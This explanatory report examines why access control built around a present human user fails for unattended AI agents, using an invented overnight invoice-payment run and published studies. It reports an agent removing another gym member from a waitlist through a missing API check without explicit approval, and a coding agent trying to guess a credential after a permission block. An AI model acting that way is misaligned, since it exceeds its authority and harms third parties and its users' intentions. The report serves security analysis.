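# Why AI agents break access control designed for a waiting human user

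## How access control works when a person is using the application

Access control governs who may use a computer system and what they may do there. Most business software relies on entry-point control, in which the system checks a person's identity and permissions when they log in or when it issues them a credential, and depends on that check afterwards. This suits a person at a screen, who picks each action, reads the result and stops at the end of the day. Companies now also give work to AI agents, programs in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An agent may keep working for hours under the authority of someone who typed one sentence and left. This causes trouble because much of what keeps entry-point control safe comes from the person, not the software.

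### From login to logout

When an accounts clerk opens her firm's invoicing application, she types a password and taps a security key. This is authentication, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines as verifying the identity of whoever is making a request. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether she may do a particular thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart because they fail differently. A system can correctly identify who sent a request and still have no grounds for allowing it.

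After the clerk logs in, the application starts a session, a period in which it treats requests from her browser as hers without asking for the password again. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this works. The application generates a random secret at least 64 bits long. The browser stores it, usually as a cookie, and sends it back with every request. NIST prefers this to asking for credentials each time, because people who must keep presenting them find workarounds. But the application then checks only the secret, which doesn't prove that the clerk is still the one making the requests.

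An accounts clerk clicks "Approve" beside an invoice. The programmer built the button to send only one kind of request, in this case to approve invoice number 4471, with her session secret attached. The application uses the secret to find her account and look up her role. A role is a job function to which an administrator has attached permissions, so the firm can decide once what all accounts clerks may do. Her role covers approvals, so the application records this one, and her screen shows the supplier, the amount and the new status. If she clicked the wrong row, she can see the mistake there and reverse the approval or ring the payments team.

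The permission check establishes only that an accounts clerk may approve invoices. The firm leaves it to her to judge whether a particular invoice is genuine and to make sure she meant to click on it.

Engineers base such checks on two old principles. Least privilege means that each user and program should have only the permissions their job requires. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every protected object. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with allowing actions because of a broad credential granted at the start. A session falls between these approaches, since the application may check the clerk's role at every click but rely all day on one proof of who she is. Saved check results can also become outdated, so if the firm moves her to another department at noon, the application has to receive that update.

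Sessions therefore have time limits. NIST requires two, one on the whole session and one on inactivity. Any activity resets the inactivity limit, but the user must authenticate again to reset the overall limit. NIST says the purpose is to confirm that the user is still present, and gives the example of someone who has walked away without logging out. When the clerk logs out at half past five, her browser discards the secret, and the application does nothing more in her name until morning.

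### Letting one program use another

People often want one program to fetch something for them from another. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. In the older model, the customer gave the printing service her password. The service had to store it, typically in readable form, and could reach far more of her account than the job needed, with no time limit. To revoke the service's access, she had to change the password, which also locked out every other program that used it. A break-in at any program that held the password exposed everything it protected.

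OAuth, the web standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for particular permissions over a particular period. In the version that Hardt calls the authorization code grant, the printing service gets its token like this:

1. The printing service sends the customer's browser to an authorisation server, a login service that the photo site trusts. With the browser go the printing service's own identifier, a return address and the scope it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as reading photos.
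2. The authorisation server asks the customer to log in, so the printing service never sees her password, and asks whether she agrees to the request.
3. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the printing service with a single-use code. Hardt recommends that the code last no more than ten minutes.
4. The printing service presents the code to the authorisation server and authenticates itself.
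5. The authorisation server confirms that the code, the printing service and the return address belong together, and issues the access token.

From then on, the printing service can make requests without the customer returning. It sends the token to the photo site with each request, and the photo site responds if the token is valid. One of Hardt's sample tokens lasts an hour. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires, again without the customer. The new token may have the same scope or a narrower one.

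When a user lets a printing service read her photos through OAuth, her consent is less specific than a click on a button would be, because the service decides which photos to read and when. Her consent also lasts after she leaves. The access token and its refresh token may stay valid long afterward, so NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that she is present. Well before anyone connected a language model to OAuth, then, services could already use a person's authority while that person wasn't watching. This was arguably tolerable because the printing service ran code that somebody had written to fetch photos and print them.

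### Moving the check from the network to the user and device

For years companies also controlled access through the network, by putting a firewall around the office systems and mostly trusting whatever was inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes two problems Google saw with this approach. An attacker who got through the firewall had fairly easy access to the privileged network behind it, and mobile devices and cloud services were making the boundary harder to enforce. Google began removing the need for a trusted internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the internet.

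*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up article, explains what Google used in place of location to control access. Google keeps an inventory of its devices and their condition, and software sorts them into trust tiers based on factors such as disk encryption and recent security patches. Each application requires a minimum tier. A central engine grants or denies access based on the user's credentials, the device's tier and the access policy. A laptop without a critical patch may be limited to the services that repair it, and Google can block all access from a laptop it knows is stolen. Google also checks more often that the user is present when a device can reach more sensitive data.

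BeyondCorp is one version of zero trust, an approach that does not treat a request's origin as a reason to trust it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then trusted. Zero trust makes that trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to each resource. NIST also warns against assuming that once someone has logged in, all their later requests are equally valid.

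It is less clear how far the warning applies in practice. NIST's definition refers to decisions for each request, but one of its basic tenets grants access for each session and accepts that the system may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". The evaluation mostly covers who is asking, what device they are using, what condition the device is in, and whether the pattern of use looks normal. The person must still, for the most part, judge whether a permitted request serves the purpose they had in mind.

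### What the arrangement relies on

Logins, sessions, roles, tokens and device checks work as well as they do because of four things about how people use software. The list is this report's own summary, and no standard or paper gives it in this form.

1. The person whom the system admits chooses each action.
2. The program offers a fixed set of actions, which its developers wrote in advance.
3. The person is present to notice errors and stop them.
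4. Activity runs at human speed and ends when the person leaves.

Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which proposes a successor to BeyondCorp, names three assumptions behind BeyondCorp that Valente and Zalewski think no longer suffice: that whoever seeks access is human, that actions happen at human speed, and that the application is the right place to draw the boundary of trust. The first two are almost the same as items in the list above. The link to the third has to be inferred, since a company can safely admit someone to a whole application when it knows which buttons the application has. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, describes the expected user in much the same way, as someone who logs in each morning, carries a device or two and generates a "trickle" of access decisions.

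*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reviews over sixty years of designs and argues that they all assumed a set of requests fixed by code that the user, or the user's organisation, trusts. With roles, designers assumed that software running under a role would behave as expected for that role. With OAuth and zero trust, they assumed that requests came from software somebody had chosen to deploy and whose behaviour somebody had specified. The paper also claims that the internet's authorisation model still assumes a human at the end of every session.

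That last claim is too strong. Background jobs and service accounts have long run with nobody watching, and NIST's zero trust guidance explicitly includes applications and other non-human entities among those that request access. All three of these 2026 sources also come from people proposing a replacement, which gives them some reason to emphasize the old model's limits. But the case that presence matters doesn't depend on them. NIST's reauthentication rules and Google's 2016 presence tests are meant to check whether the user is still there, and neither would be needed if presence made no difference to safety.

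The fixed set of actions seems the most important of the four, because it holds even where the others fail. The printing service keeps its access after the customer leaves, and it fetches photos faster than she could, but it still does only what its programmers wrote it to do.

A login keeps strangers out, and a role limits what an account can reach, whoever or whatever is using it. These entry checks were never meant to supply the judgement that came with the person, so the four are not a list of defects in them.

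### Agents, tool calls, harnesses and MCP

The word "agent" has a loose life in marketing. Here it means software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Valente and Zalewski have a narrower group in mind, AI systems that act autonomously on behalf of a user or team within an enterprise, and most of the access control problems arise there. The person whose request starts the work, and whose authority the agent uses, is the initiating user. All the work on one task, from the request to the final action, is a run. (Silverlock uses "agent" for the run itself, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two.)

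A language model by itself only produces output, usually text. It affects other systems through tools, which are functions in outside software, such as a database query or a command to send mail. According to Surapani and colleagues, the surrounding software first gives the model a description of each available tool. The model then writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its parameters. For the clerk's invoice, the name might be "approve_invoice" and the parameter 4471. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step.

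The software around the model, called the harness, is ordinary code that carries out the model's tool calls and holds the credentials. So when an agent approves an invoice, the harness sends the request to the invoicing application under whatever token the harness has.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spares developers much of the work of writing a separate connection between every model and every tool. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol. In the foundation's terms, the host is the AI application that the user talks to, the server is the program that provides tools and data, and the client is the connector between them, which sits inside the host. The server lists its tools, and the model can then call them.

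Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase within the year. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. An MCP server in front of the clerk's invoicing application would offer invoice approval as another such tool and leave the invoice number for the model to fill in.

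## How an agent's run differs from an ordinary program's

When a clerk hands her invoices to an agent, she no longer chooses each action. The agent works in a loop, and on each pass it makes choices that a clerk or a programmer used to make.

An invented example, the invoice run, shows where those choices go. At 17:00 an accounts clerk tells an agent to "sort out the overdue supplier invoices". Her firm has given the agent tools to read mail, read the ledger, send mail and create payments. She logs off at 17:05 and goes home, and the agent works until 23:00. Six of its tool calls look like this:

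| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17:01 | read_ledger (status: unpaid; due before: today) | 14 invoices from 9 suppliers |
| 17:03 | search_mail (words: "overdue"; period: last 60 days) | 22 messages |
| 17:40 | read_mail (message: 8812) | Harlow Paper, a supplier in Toronto, asks for £2,310 on invoice 4502. The ledger shows £2,130. |
| 17:42 | send_mail (to: Harlow's accounts office; text: a question about the amount) | Sent |
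| 20:15 | read_mail (message: 8847) | Harlow confirms £2,310 and attaches a corrected invoice |
| 20:16 | create_payment (payee: Harlow Paper; amount: £2,310; reference: 4502) | Payment created |

The clerk was still at her desk when the agent made the calls at 17:01 and 17:03, which only looked things up. She had left before it sent or paid anything.

### The choices in the loop

The agent starts by interpreting the request. "Sort out" could mean paying the invoices, listing them for a manager or disputing the ones that look wrong. Here the model takes it to mean paying what the firm owes and querying anything that doesn't add up. The invoicing application never had to interpret what the clerk wanted, because she decided that herself and pressed a button whose function a programmer had fixed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which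 sets standards for online identity, treats clicks and form entries as clear, auditable expressions of the user's intent. An agent may instead get a scanned invoice and a voice command, and must infer how much authority the user meant to give. South considers this ambiguity a main reason why agents need new forms of authorisation.

Next the model plans to list the unpaid invoices, find the related mail, compare the two, and pay. In the application, the clerk decided which invoice to deal with first, and the programmer decided the order of steps within each task. The programmer might, for instance, have blocked payment until someone approved the invoice. The agent's plan is only text the model produced, so it can leave out the approval step unless other software enforces it.

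The model then chooses a tool and writes its parameters. When the clerk paid an invoice on screen, she chose the action and the row, and the application copied the payee and amount from the ledger. At 20:16 the model wrote the payee, amount and reference itself, taking the amount from an email.

The model may change its plan when a result comes back. In the application, the clerk read the screen and decided what to do next, while the code handled results the programmer had foreseen, such as a rejected payment. Nobody at the firm wrote a rule for a supplier who asks for £180 more than the ledger shows, but the agent found the difference, postponed the payment and wrote to Harlow. Agents get much of their value from handling cases like this. An ordinary program would have paid the wrong amount or stopped with an error for the clerk to look at.

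An ordinary program ends when it reaches the end of its code, and a clerk stops when she is satisfied or it's time to go home. An agent usually stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, which may take many rounds. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a run in which the agent couldn't complete its task because the source files belonged to the computer's administrator account. The agent had evidence of this by round 13, but it made 67 more requests, including one at round 69 to guess a credential, and stopped only because it hit the 80-round limit. In a paired run with an extra tool, the agent escalated the problem at round 43 and submitted a ticket. These two runs are examples and don't show how agents behave on average.

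Developers can take the decision about when to stop away from the model. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which agents check the proofs in statistics papers. An ordinary script controls the agents and ends the work once each result has either a verdict or a written explanation, or if a session makes no progress. A second model can also make the decision. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) describes a separate grader that sends the agent back to revise its work until it meets a set standard. Anthropic says this raised success by up to 10 points on the hardest problems in its internal benchmarks.

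An agent's run can end normally without the agent having done the job. Anthropic's scheduled tasks run its coding agent, Claude Code, at set times. The label "Succeeded" on one of these runs means only that the session ended without a reported failure. The user has to open the transcript to find out whether the agent did the work.

### Nightly jobs and service accounts

Firms have run programs overnight for decades. A nightly job might start at 02:00, find every approved invoice that is due, and send each payment to the supplier's bank account on file. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and nobody watches it. Firms accept this, so the lack of supervision alone doesn't explain why an agent that works until 23:00 is a concern.

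An agent's run differs from an ordinary program's in who chose the actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) summarises the difference as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster accepts that background services, automated traders and spacecraft already act for long periods without anyone prompting them. But people wrote these systems' policies, the rules that connect what a system observes to what it does, in advance. One of Foster's examples is a Kubernetes operator, which keeps a group of servers in a state that an engineer has specified. If the servers drift from that state, the operator applies a known sequence of corrections. An agent given a goal in plain language instead generates a course of action that did not exist before someone stated the goal.

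Before the nightly job runs, an engineer can read the query that selects the invoices and confirm that the job pays only approved ones. The job may still contain a bug, and may repeat it on every invoice, but the engineer can tell from the code what the job is able to do. Fixed code also makes careless permissions less dangerous. If an administrator gives the job's service account the right to change suppliers' bank details, this usually does no harm, because no line of the job's code uses that right. If an agent runs under the same account and has a tool for changing bank details, the model might use that tool on any night.

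The boundary between the two is not sharp. Foster points out that a trained model is itself a fixed function, and that an agent can act only within its tools, permissions and computing budget. Some products also start an agent on a fixed schedule, like an ordinary job, but let the model work out how to do the task. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of telling an agent to take the top bug from a team's tracker every night at 2am, attempt a fix and open a draft of the change.

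With an attended assistant, the model also chooses the actions, but the user is there to object. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work at about half of their prompts, often to correct it or report that something had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had found the opposite pattern in the company's own data, where Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. It is therefore unsettled how often agents will notice their own uncertainty, but in both sets of data a user was there to answer when the agent asked.

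| Case | Who fixes the actions | Is anyone watching? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive application: the clerk approves invoices on screen | A programmer fixes the possible actions, and the clerk picks each one | Yes, the clerk |
| Scheduled job: a program pays approved invoices at 02:00 | A programmer, in advance | No |
| Assistant with its user present: the clerk follows the agent's work as it goes | The model, during the run | Yes, if the clerk pays attention |
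| Unattended agent: the invoice run | The model, during the run | No |

The scheduled job has no observer but runs fixed code, whereas the unattended agent has neither an observer nor fixed code. No engineer could have found the payment to Harlow Paper by reading code in advance, and the clerk wasn't there to see it happen. An attended assistant can come close to the same situation. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in over 40% of sessions.

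A firm can restore some of what the fixed code provided by listing an agent's permissions before it runs. *KAPPA* takes this approach because "unattended agents need permissions that a person cannot grant on the spot". Its agents may run the project's own scripts, and the system refuses everything else, including network access and edits to the paper under review. After each session, a script counts the refusals and halts the work if the system has blocked commands that should have run. This is practical for proof checking, where the developers know which commands the task needs. Such a list would be harder to write for a task like "sort out the overdue supplier invoices".

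### How long agents work alone

The most cited measurements come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. It measured turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because it rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed alongside better models. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

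Baumann and colleagues later measured turn length independently, using logs that run to September 2026. Their median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, nine turns in ten take less than a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes. The difference between this figure and the earlier 45 minutes does not show growth, because open-source developers who publish their logs are a different group from Claude Code's users as a whole. In both studies, almost all turns were short and a very small number lasted most of an hour.

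Heavy users get far more agent time by running several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, equivalent to almost three agents working around the clock. These totals combine the time of parallel agents, so they don't show how long any single run lasted. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's staff are unusual. They have no limits on use, and about two thirds of users outside the company never ran two turns at once during the week studied.

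A single run can last much longer than an hour if someone sets it up that way. *AgentTime* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which two agents had to re-implement existing programs without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and up to 177, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average and passed nearly as many tests (60.5% against 65.1%). The length of a run therefore depends a good deal on the agent as well as the task. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run in which an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, built a design tool over about 25 hours without interruption. The developer who ran it called it an experiment, not a production rollout.

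These durations are different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model, though people sometimes confuse them. The time horizon describes how long a task would take a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it does not mean how long an agent can act alone. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in twenty minutes, or spend all night on a job that would take a person an hour.

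Surveys of businesses suggest that most agents were closely supervised, at least until recently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Yet 15 of the 20 teams studied in depth had agents that could work while the user did something else, and some processed requests in overnight batches. The survey is now a year old and its participants volunteered, so it is a rough guide to present practice.

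All the turn measurements have a more serious gap when it comes to unattended work. Anthropic's covers only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude turns run as part of a batch script. Anthropic also sees calls from agents its customers build, but it cannot reliably link them into whole runs. An agent like the one in the invoice run could work every night without appearing in these percentiles.

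### Products that run without the user

Some companies sell agents that run while the user is away. Anthropic runs scheduled tasks on its own servers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. A task can start on a schedule, as often as once an hour, or in response to a call from another program or an event in a code repository. Anthropic treats the stored instruction as evidence that an authorised session saved the text earlier, but not as live input from the user, so the agent cannot count it as consent to anything that comes up during the run. Some actions still pause the run until someone answers.

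OpenAI sells agents whose situation is closer to the clerk's. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares, and that can run on a schedule or while everyone is away. OpenAI's own accounting team built one to prepare parts of the month-end close, such as journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations. It finishes in minutes and produces working papers for people to review, so it is much less risky than an agent that creates payments for six hours.

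Other products run continuously. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports on OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the chat. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, group Dots with Meta's Muse and similar agents, and note that these agents bring consequential decisions back to the user. Muse, for instance, asks before sending a message or buying something.

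In one test, the research system *GenericAgent* (2026) started a session without a request from its user, who had been away for more than 30 minutes. It chose maintenance tasks from built-in routines. Its developers had ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

The invoice run is permissive by these standards. Muse would have asked before sending the email at 17:42, and OpenAI lets a firm choose whether a workspace agent must ask before sensitive steps such as sending mail. If the clerk's firm had required this, the agent would have asked about Harlow Paper at 17:42, when the office was empty, and the invoice would still have been unpaid when the clerk came in the next morning.

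## When the model chooses the tool and fills in the parameters

At 20:16 the payment service received a request to send Harlow Paper £2,310. It made the payment because the token was valid, its scope covered creating payments, Harlow was a supplier on file and the amount was under the limit. None of these checks established whether the clerk wanted to pay Harlow that amount.

When the clerk used the payment screen herself, a request to pay an invoice was some evidence that she wanted it paid, because she normally had to look at the row and click. A request from the agent shows only that the model wrote it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is allowed to take. The gap between the two exists even when everyone is honest, but an attacker can exploit it by planting instructions in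 what the agent reads.

### Three sets of actions

Three sets make the gap easier to describe:

- **P** is the set of actions the credential permits, meaning those the service will carry out for whoever presents it.
- **A** is the set of actions the application's code offers through its screens and buttons.
- **I** is the set of actions the user intended.

With a conventional application, the clerk can take only the actions in the overlap of A and P. If she clicks a button for an action her role doesn't allow, the service refuses the request. If her role allows an action that no screen offers, she has no ordinary way to request it. She can still mistakenly choose an action in the overlap that lies outside I, but she chooses one action at a time with her own intention in mind.

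An agent doesn't use the screens, so the calls its tools allow replace A. A narrow tool, such as one that approves an invoice given only its number, leaves the agent with about as many options as the screen did. The create_payment tool accepts any payee and any amount, so it covers nearly every payment in P. A web browser or a command line may allow even more actions. With a general tool, the possible mistakes expand to almost everything in P outside I.

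I is the hardest set to determine, because the agent has to infer it from one sentence. The payment of £2,310 to Harlow, £180 more than the ledger showed, was in P. It was outside A if the screen takes its amounts from the ledger. Whether it was in I is unclear, because the clerk might have been glad to have the matter settled or might have wanted a manager to look at the 8% increase.

### Forty payments or two million

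Suppose the firm's payment screen lists 40 approved invoices that evening, including the 14 overdue ones. The code fixes the payee and amount on each row, so the clerk can make 40 different payments. The agent's token allows any whole-pound amount up to £5,000 to any of the firm's 400 suppliers, which gives

5,000 amounts × 400 suppliers = 2,000,000 possible payments.

Suppose also that by "sort out" the clerk meant paying the 14 overdue invoices at the amounts in the ledger. On the screen, she could then make 26 unwanted payments, all to suppliers whose approved invoices were not yet due. The token permits 1,999,986 unwanted payments, including payments to the wrong supplier, payments of the wrong amount, and payments for goods that nobody ordered. The screen also removes an invoice once the firm has paid it, whereas the token would allow the same payment ten times.

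These figures count possible payments, not how likely each one is. A model doesn't choose payments at random, and most of the two million would never come up. But on the screen, code rules out all but 26 of the wrong payments, whereas with the token, the firm depends on the model to avoid nearly two million. The token still limits any single mistake to £5,000 and to a supplier the firm already deals with.

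### Rules in the screen and rules in the service

The payment service could do the matching itself. It would require an invoice number with every payment and refuse the payment unless that invoice is approved, unpaid, and for the same payee and amount. P would then contain only the same 40 payments that the screen offers, however general the agent's tool is.

| Arrangement | Possible payments | Unwanted payments among them |
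|---|---|---|
| The clerk uses the screen, which fixes payee and amount | 40 | 26 |
| The agent calls a service that checks only the token, the supplier list and the £5,000 limit | 2,000,000 | 1,999,986 |
| The agent calls a service that also matches each payment to an approved invoice | 40 | 26 |

This reply is correct, and it shows that the weakness lies in rules that programmers put only in the user interface. They do this because a list of valid choices is convenient for the user, and if the service was built for one screen, repeating the check behind it can look like wasted work. Security engineers have long warned against this, because anyone who writes a request by hand can bypass the screen. Few accounts clerks ever try, but an agent that calls the service directly bypasses the screen's rules without trying to evade them.

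If the rule moved into the service, the service would refuse Harlow's £2,310 until somebody approved the corrected invoice, so the agent could no longer settle the discrepancy by itself. Many finance directors would prefer that. If a bank or software supplier runs the service, the firm may be unable to change it. The firm can instead put a narrower tool in front of the service. The tool would accept an invoice number and look up the payee and amount. This works only if the agent has no other route to the same account, such as a browser that is already logged in.

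The firm can match payments against its list of approved invoices, but it has no list of approved emails. In an ordinary mail program the clerk can write anything to anyone, so A was never much smaller than P, and her judgement was the main limit. Wei and Xiong note that permission to send mail does not specify which mail. When the service sent the agent's message at 17:42, there was no rule in the screen that an engineer could simply have moved into the service.

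### The gym waiting list

In a case from Australia, a service lacked a check it should have had. Andrew Bird, head of AI at the software company Affinda, asked OpenClaw to get him places in popular gym classes. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program, and his was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the case to 30 April 2026, but it drew wide attention only in August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it.

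Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he had given the agent permission to act on his behalf. The agent used the booking service's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, and found that it could book classes months before they were supposed to open. Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, then raised the possibility of moving up. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent replied that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that Bird was now third. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it said it couldn't.

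The agent seems to have had only a member's access, and Men's Fitness reports that it didn't use a stolen password. The booking service checked for permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled. If so, any member who sent the right request could have cancelled any other member's place.

This was an access control failure in the booking service. The gym presumably never meant members to cancel one another's places, but the service accepted the request, so the action was in P by oversight. In the invoice run, by contrast, the firm deliberately gave the agent a token that covers payments, and the payment service works as designed. The gym case shows that an agent on a routine errand can find and use a missing check that an ordinary customer would probably never notice. It doesn't show an agent causing harm through a service that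 enforced its rules properly.

Accounts differ on what Bird asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while Men's Fitness reports that he asked whether this was possible. If he only asked whether it was possible, the agent removed someone in response to a question. In its advice on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, notes that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. It connects the incident to specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. A working check on cancellations would have protected the other customer, but the agent would still have been willing to test a destructive action on a real person's booking.

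The story rests largely on Bird's word. Information Age found that many people were sceptical because his employer sells AI products. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, he declined an interview and deleted his blog post without explaining why. The software company told ABC News that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject such behaviour, so the case is a poor guide to how often it happens.

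### Two plans for the same goal

Checks in the service can limit individual actions, but an agent may also be able to choose between whole plans that need different authority. In Wei and Xiong's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the third quarter's expenses and send the summary to her manager, Alice. The assistant could read the receipts and write the summary on the user's own device, then send it. Or it could upload the receipts to an online analysis service and send Alice the result. Alice may receive the same summary either way, but the second plan also gives an outside company the receipts. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that completing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

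Least privilege doesn't settle which plan to use. In the local plan, the assistant reads the receipts and discloses the summary to Alice. The hosted plan also requires it to disclose the receipts to the analysis service. If an administrator grants exactly the three permissions that the hosted plan needs, the assistant uses all of them. Wei and Xiong call such a grant exact and still excessive, because the local plan doesn't need the extra disclosure.

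They propose two measures that separate these ideas. The authority footprint ratio is the share of granted effects that the run actually used, here 3/3, or 1, which looks perfect. The over-grant index compares the grant C with E, the smallest set of effects that would allow any adequate plan:

over-grant index = (number of effects in C but not in E) ÷ (number of effects in C or E or both)

This is 1/3 for the hosted plan and 0 for a grant that fits the local plan. The index detects the unnecessary disclosure only if someone has first found the smallest adequate plan. That is feasible in a benchmark whose designers have listed the possible plans, but it would be much harder for a request like "sort out the overdue supplier invoices". Wei and Xiong acknowledge that they have not yet validated the measures at scale.

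It is also hard for an administrator to set permissions before the run, because the plan doesn't exist yet. An engineer can read the code for a nightly payment job and list the permissions it needs, but what the invoice run needed depended on what the agent found. If all 14 invoices had matched the suppliers' emails, the agent would have needed only to read the ledger, read mail and create payments. Because of Harlow's extra £180, it also needed to send mail, and nobody knew that until 17:40. If a supplier had changed banks, it might have needed the supplier records as well.

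At 17:00, the administrator can grant enough permissions for every plausible plan, but most of them will go unused on most nights. If she grants only enough for the expected plan, the agent gets stuck when it needs to write to Harlow. Zhou and Zhang describe the requirement as leaving room for useful discovery while limiting the actions that may follow. Some systems try to meet it by adjusting permissions to the task during the run, but then something has to decide whether each new permission is justified.

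The administrator can narrow the agent's choice somewhat by limiting parameters as well as tools. She could allow it to send mail only to addresses already on file for the nine suppliers with overdue invoices. The agent could then email Harlow about the invoice amount but couldn't write to an address outside that list. She would still have to foresee that the agent might need to email suppliers, and restricting the addresses would not control what the agent wrote.

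### How restrictions get lost between systems

Even when the user states a restriction clearly, it may not reach the service that carries out the action. Wei and Xiong trace an instruction to send a particular summary to Alice. The system turns it into a token that permits sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the token is valid. No step enforces the requirement that this summary go to Alice.

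The same thing happens to the clerk's request. She asked the agent to deal with *overdue* invoices, but the token's scope covers creating payments and can't limit them to overdue invoices. The payment service then checks only the token, the supplier and the limit. The clerk meant to authorize 14 payments, but the agent has permission for two million, even though every component worked correctly. This did little harm when the clerk used the screen, because she selected the overdue invoices herself.

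Wei and Xiong express the loss mathematically. Let R be a rule, and let [R] be the set of effects it permits. Let τ(R) be the same rule after one system has translated it for the next. In their model, the translation keeps the list of permitted actions but drops any condition that the next system can't express. Then

[R] ⊆ [τ(R)],

which means that the translated rule permits everything the original did, and possibly more. It permits strictly more whenever a dropped condition had excluded something. In the invoice run, [R] holds 14 payments and [τ(R)] holds 2,000,000. The result follows almost directly from how they define translation, so it is no great discovery, but it gives engineers a definite thing to test. At each boundary, they can compare what the rule permitted before and after, and so find the step where a condition disappeared.

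To prevent the loss, each message would have to carry its conditions in a form the receiving system can enforce. Wei and Xiong report that MCP has no built-in fields for this, and neither does A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Zhou and Zhang likewise describe both protocols as standardising coarse scopes. A developer can still write a tool that enforces "overdue invoices only" for one firm, but another firm's system won't automatically recognise the condition.

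### Permitted reads that combine

An agent can combine several permitted reads into a disclosure that nobody approved. Administrators may grant read access more freely than payment access because reading looks safer. Suppose the firm's ledger records a £180 payment to a clinic on 3 March under a staff health scheme, without a name. An email in the clerk's inbox says a colleague will miss the stock count that day for an appointment. Neither record alone identifies the patient. An agent looking for the reason behind the payment might connect them and name the colleague in a message to the managers. It would have permission to read the ledger, read the email and send the message.

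The clerk could have made the same connection, but she would probably have kept it to herself. The accounting application and the mail program never shared this information, so the two records were connected only in her mind. An agent puts both into the text the model works from, and the model may use either in anything it writes later. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, but separate tokens for reading and sending don't express this distinction.

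Wei and Xiong address the problem by attaching labels that travel with the data. Anything derived from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them. If finance staff and managers may see the ledger entry, and the clerk's team and managers may see the email, only people allowed to see both may see a sentence based on them. This would stop the agent from sending the sentence to a supplier.

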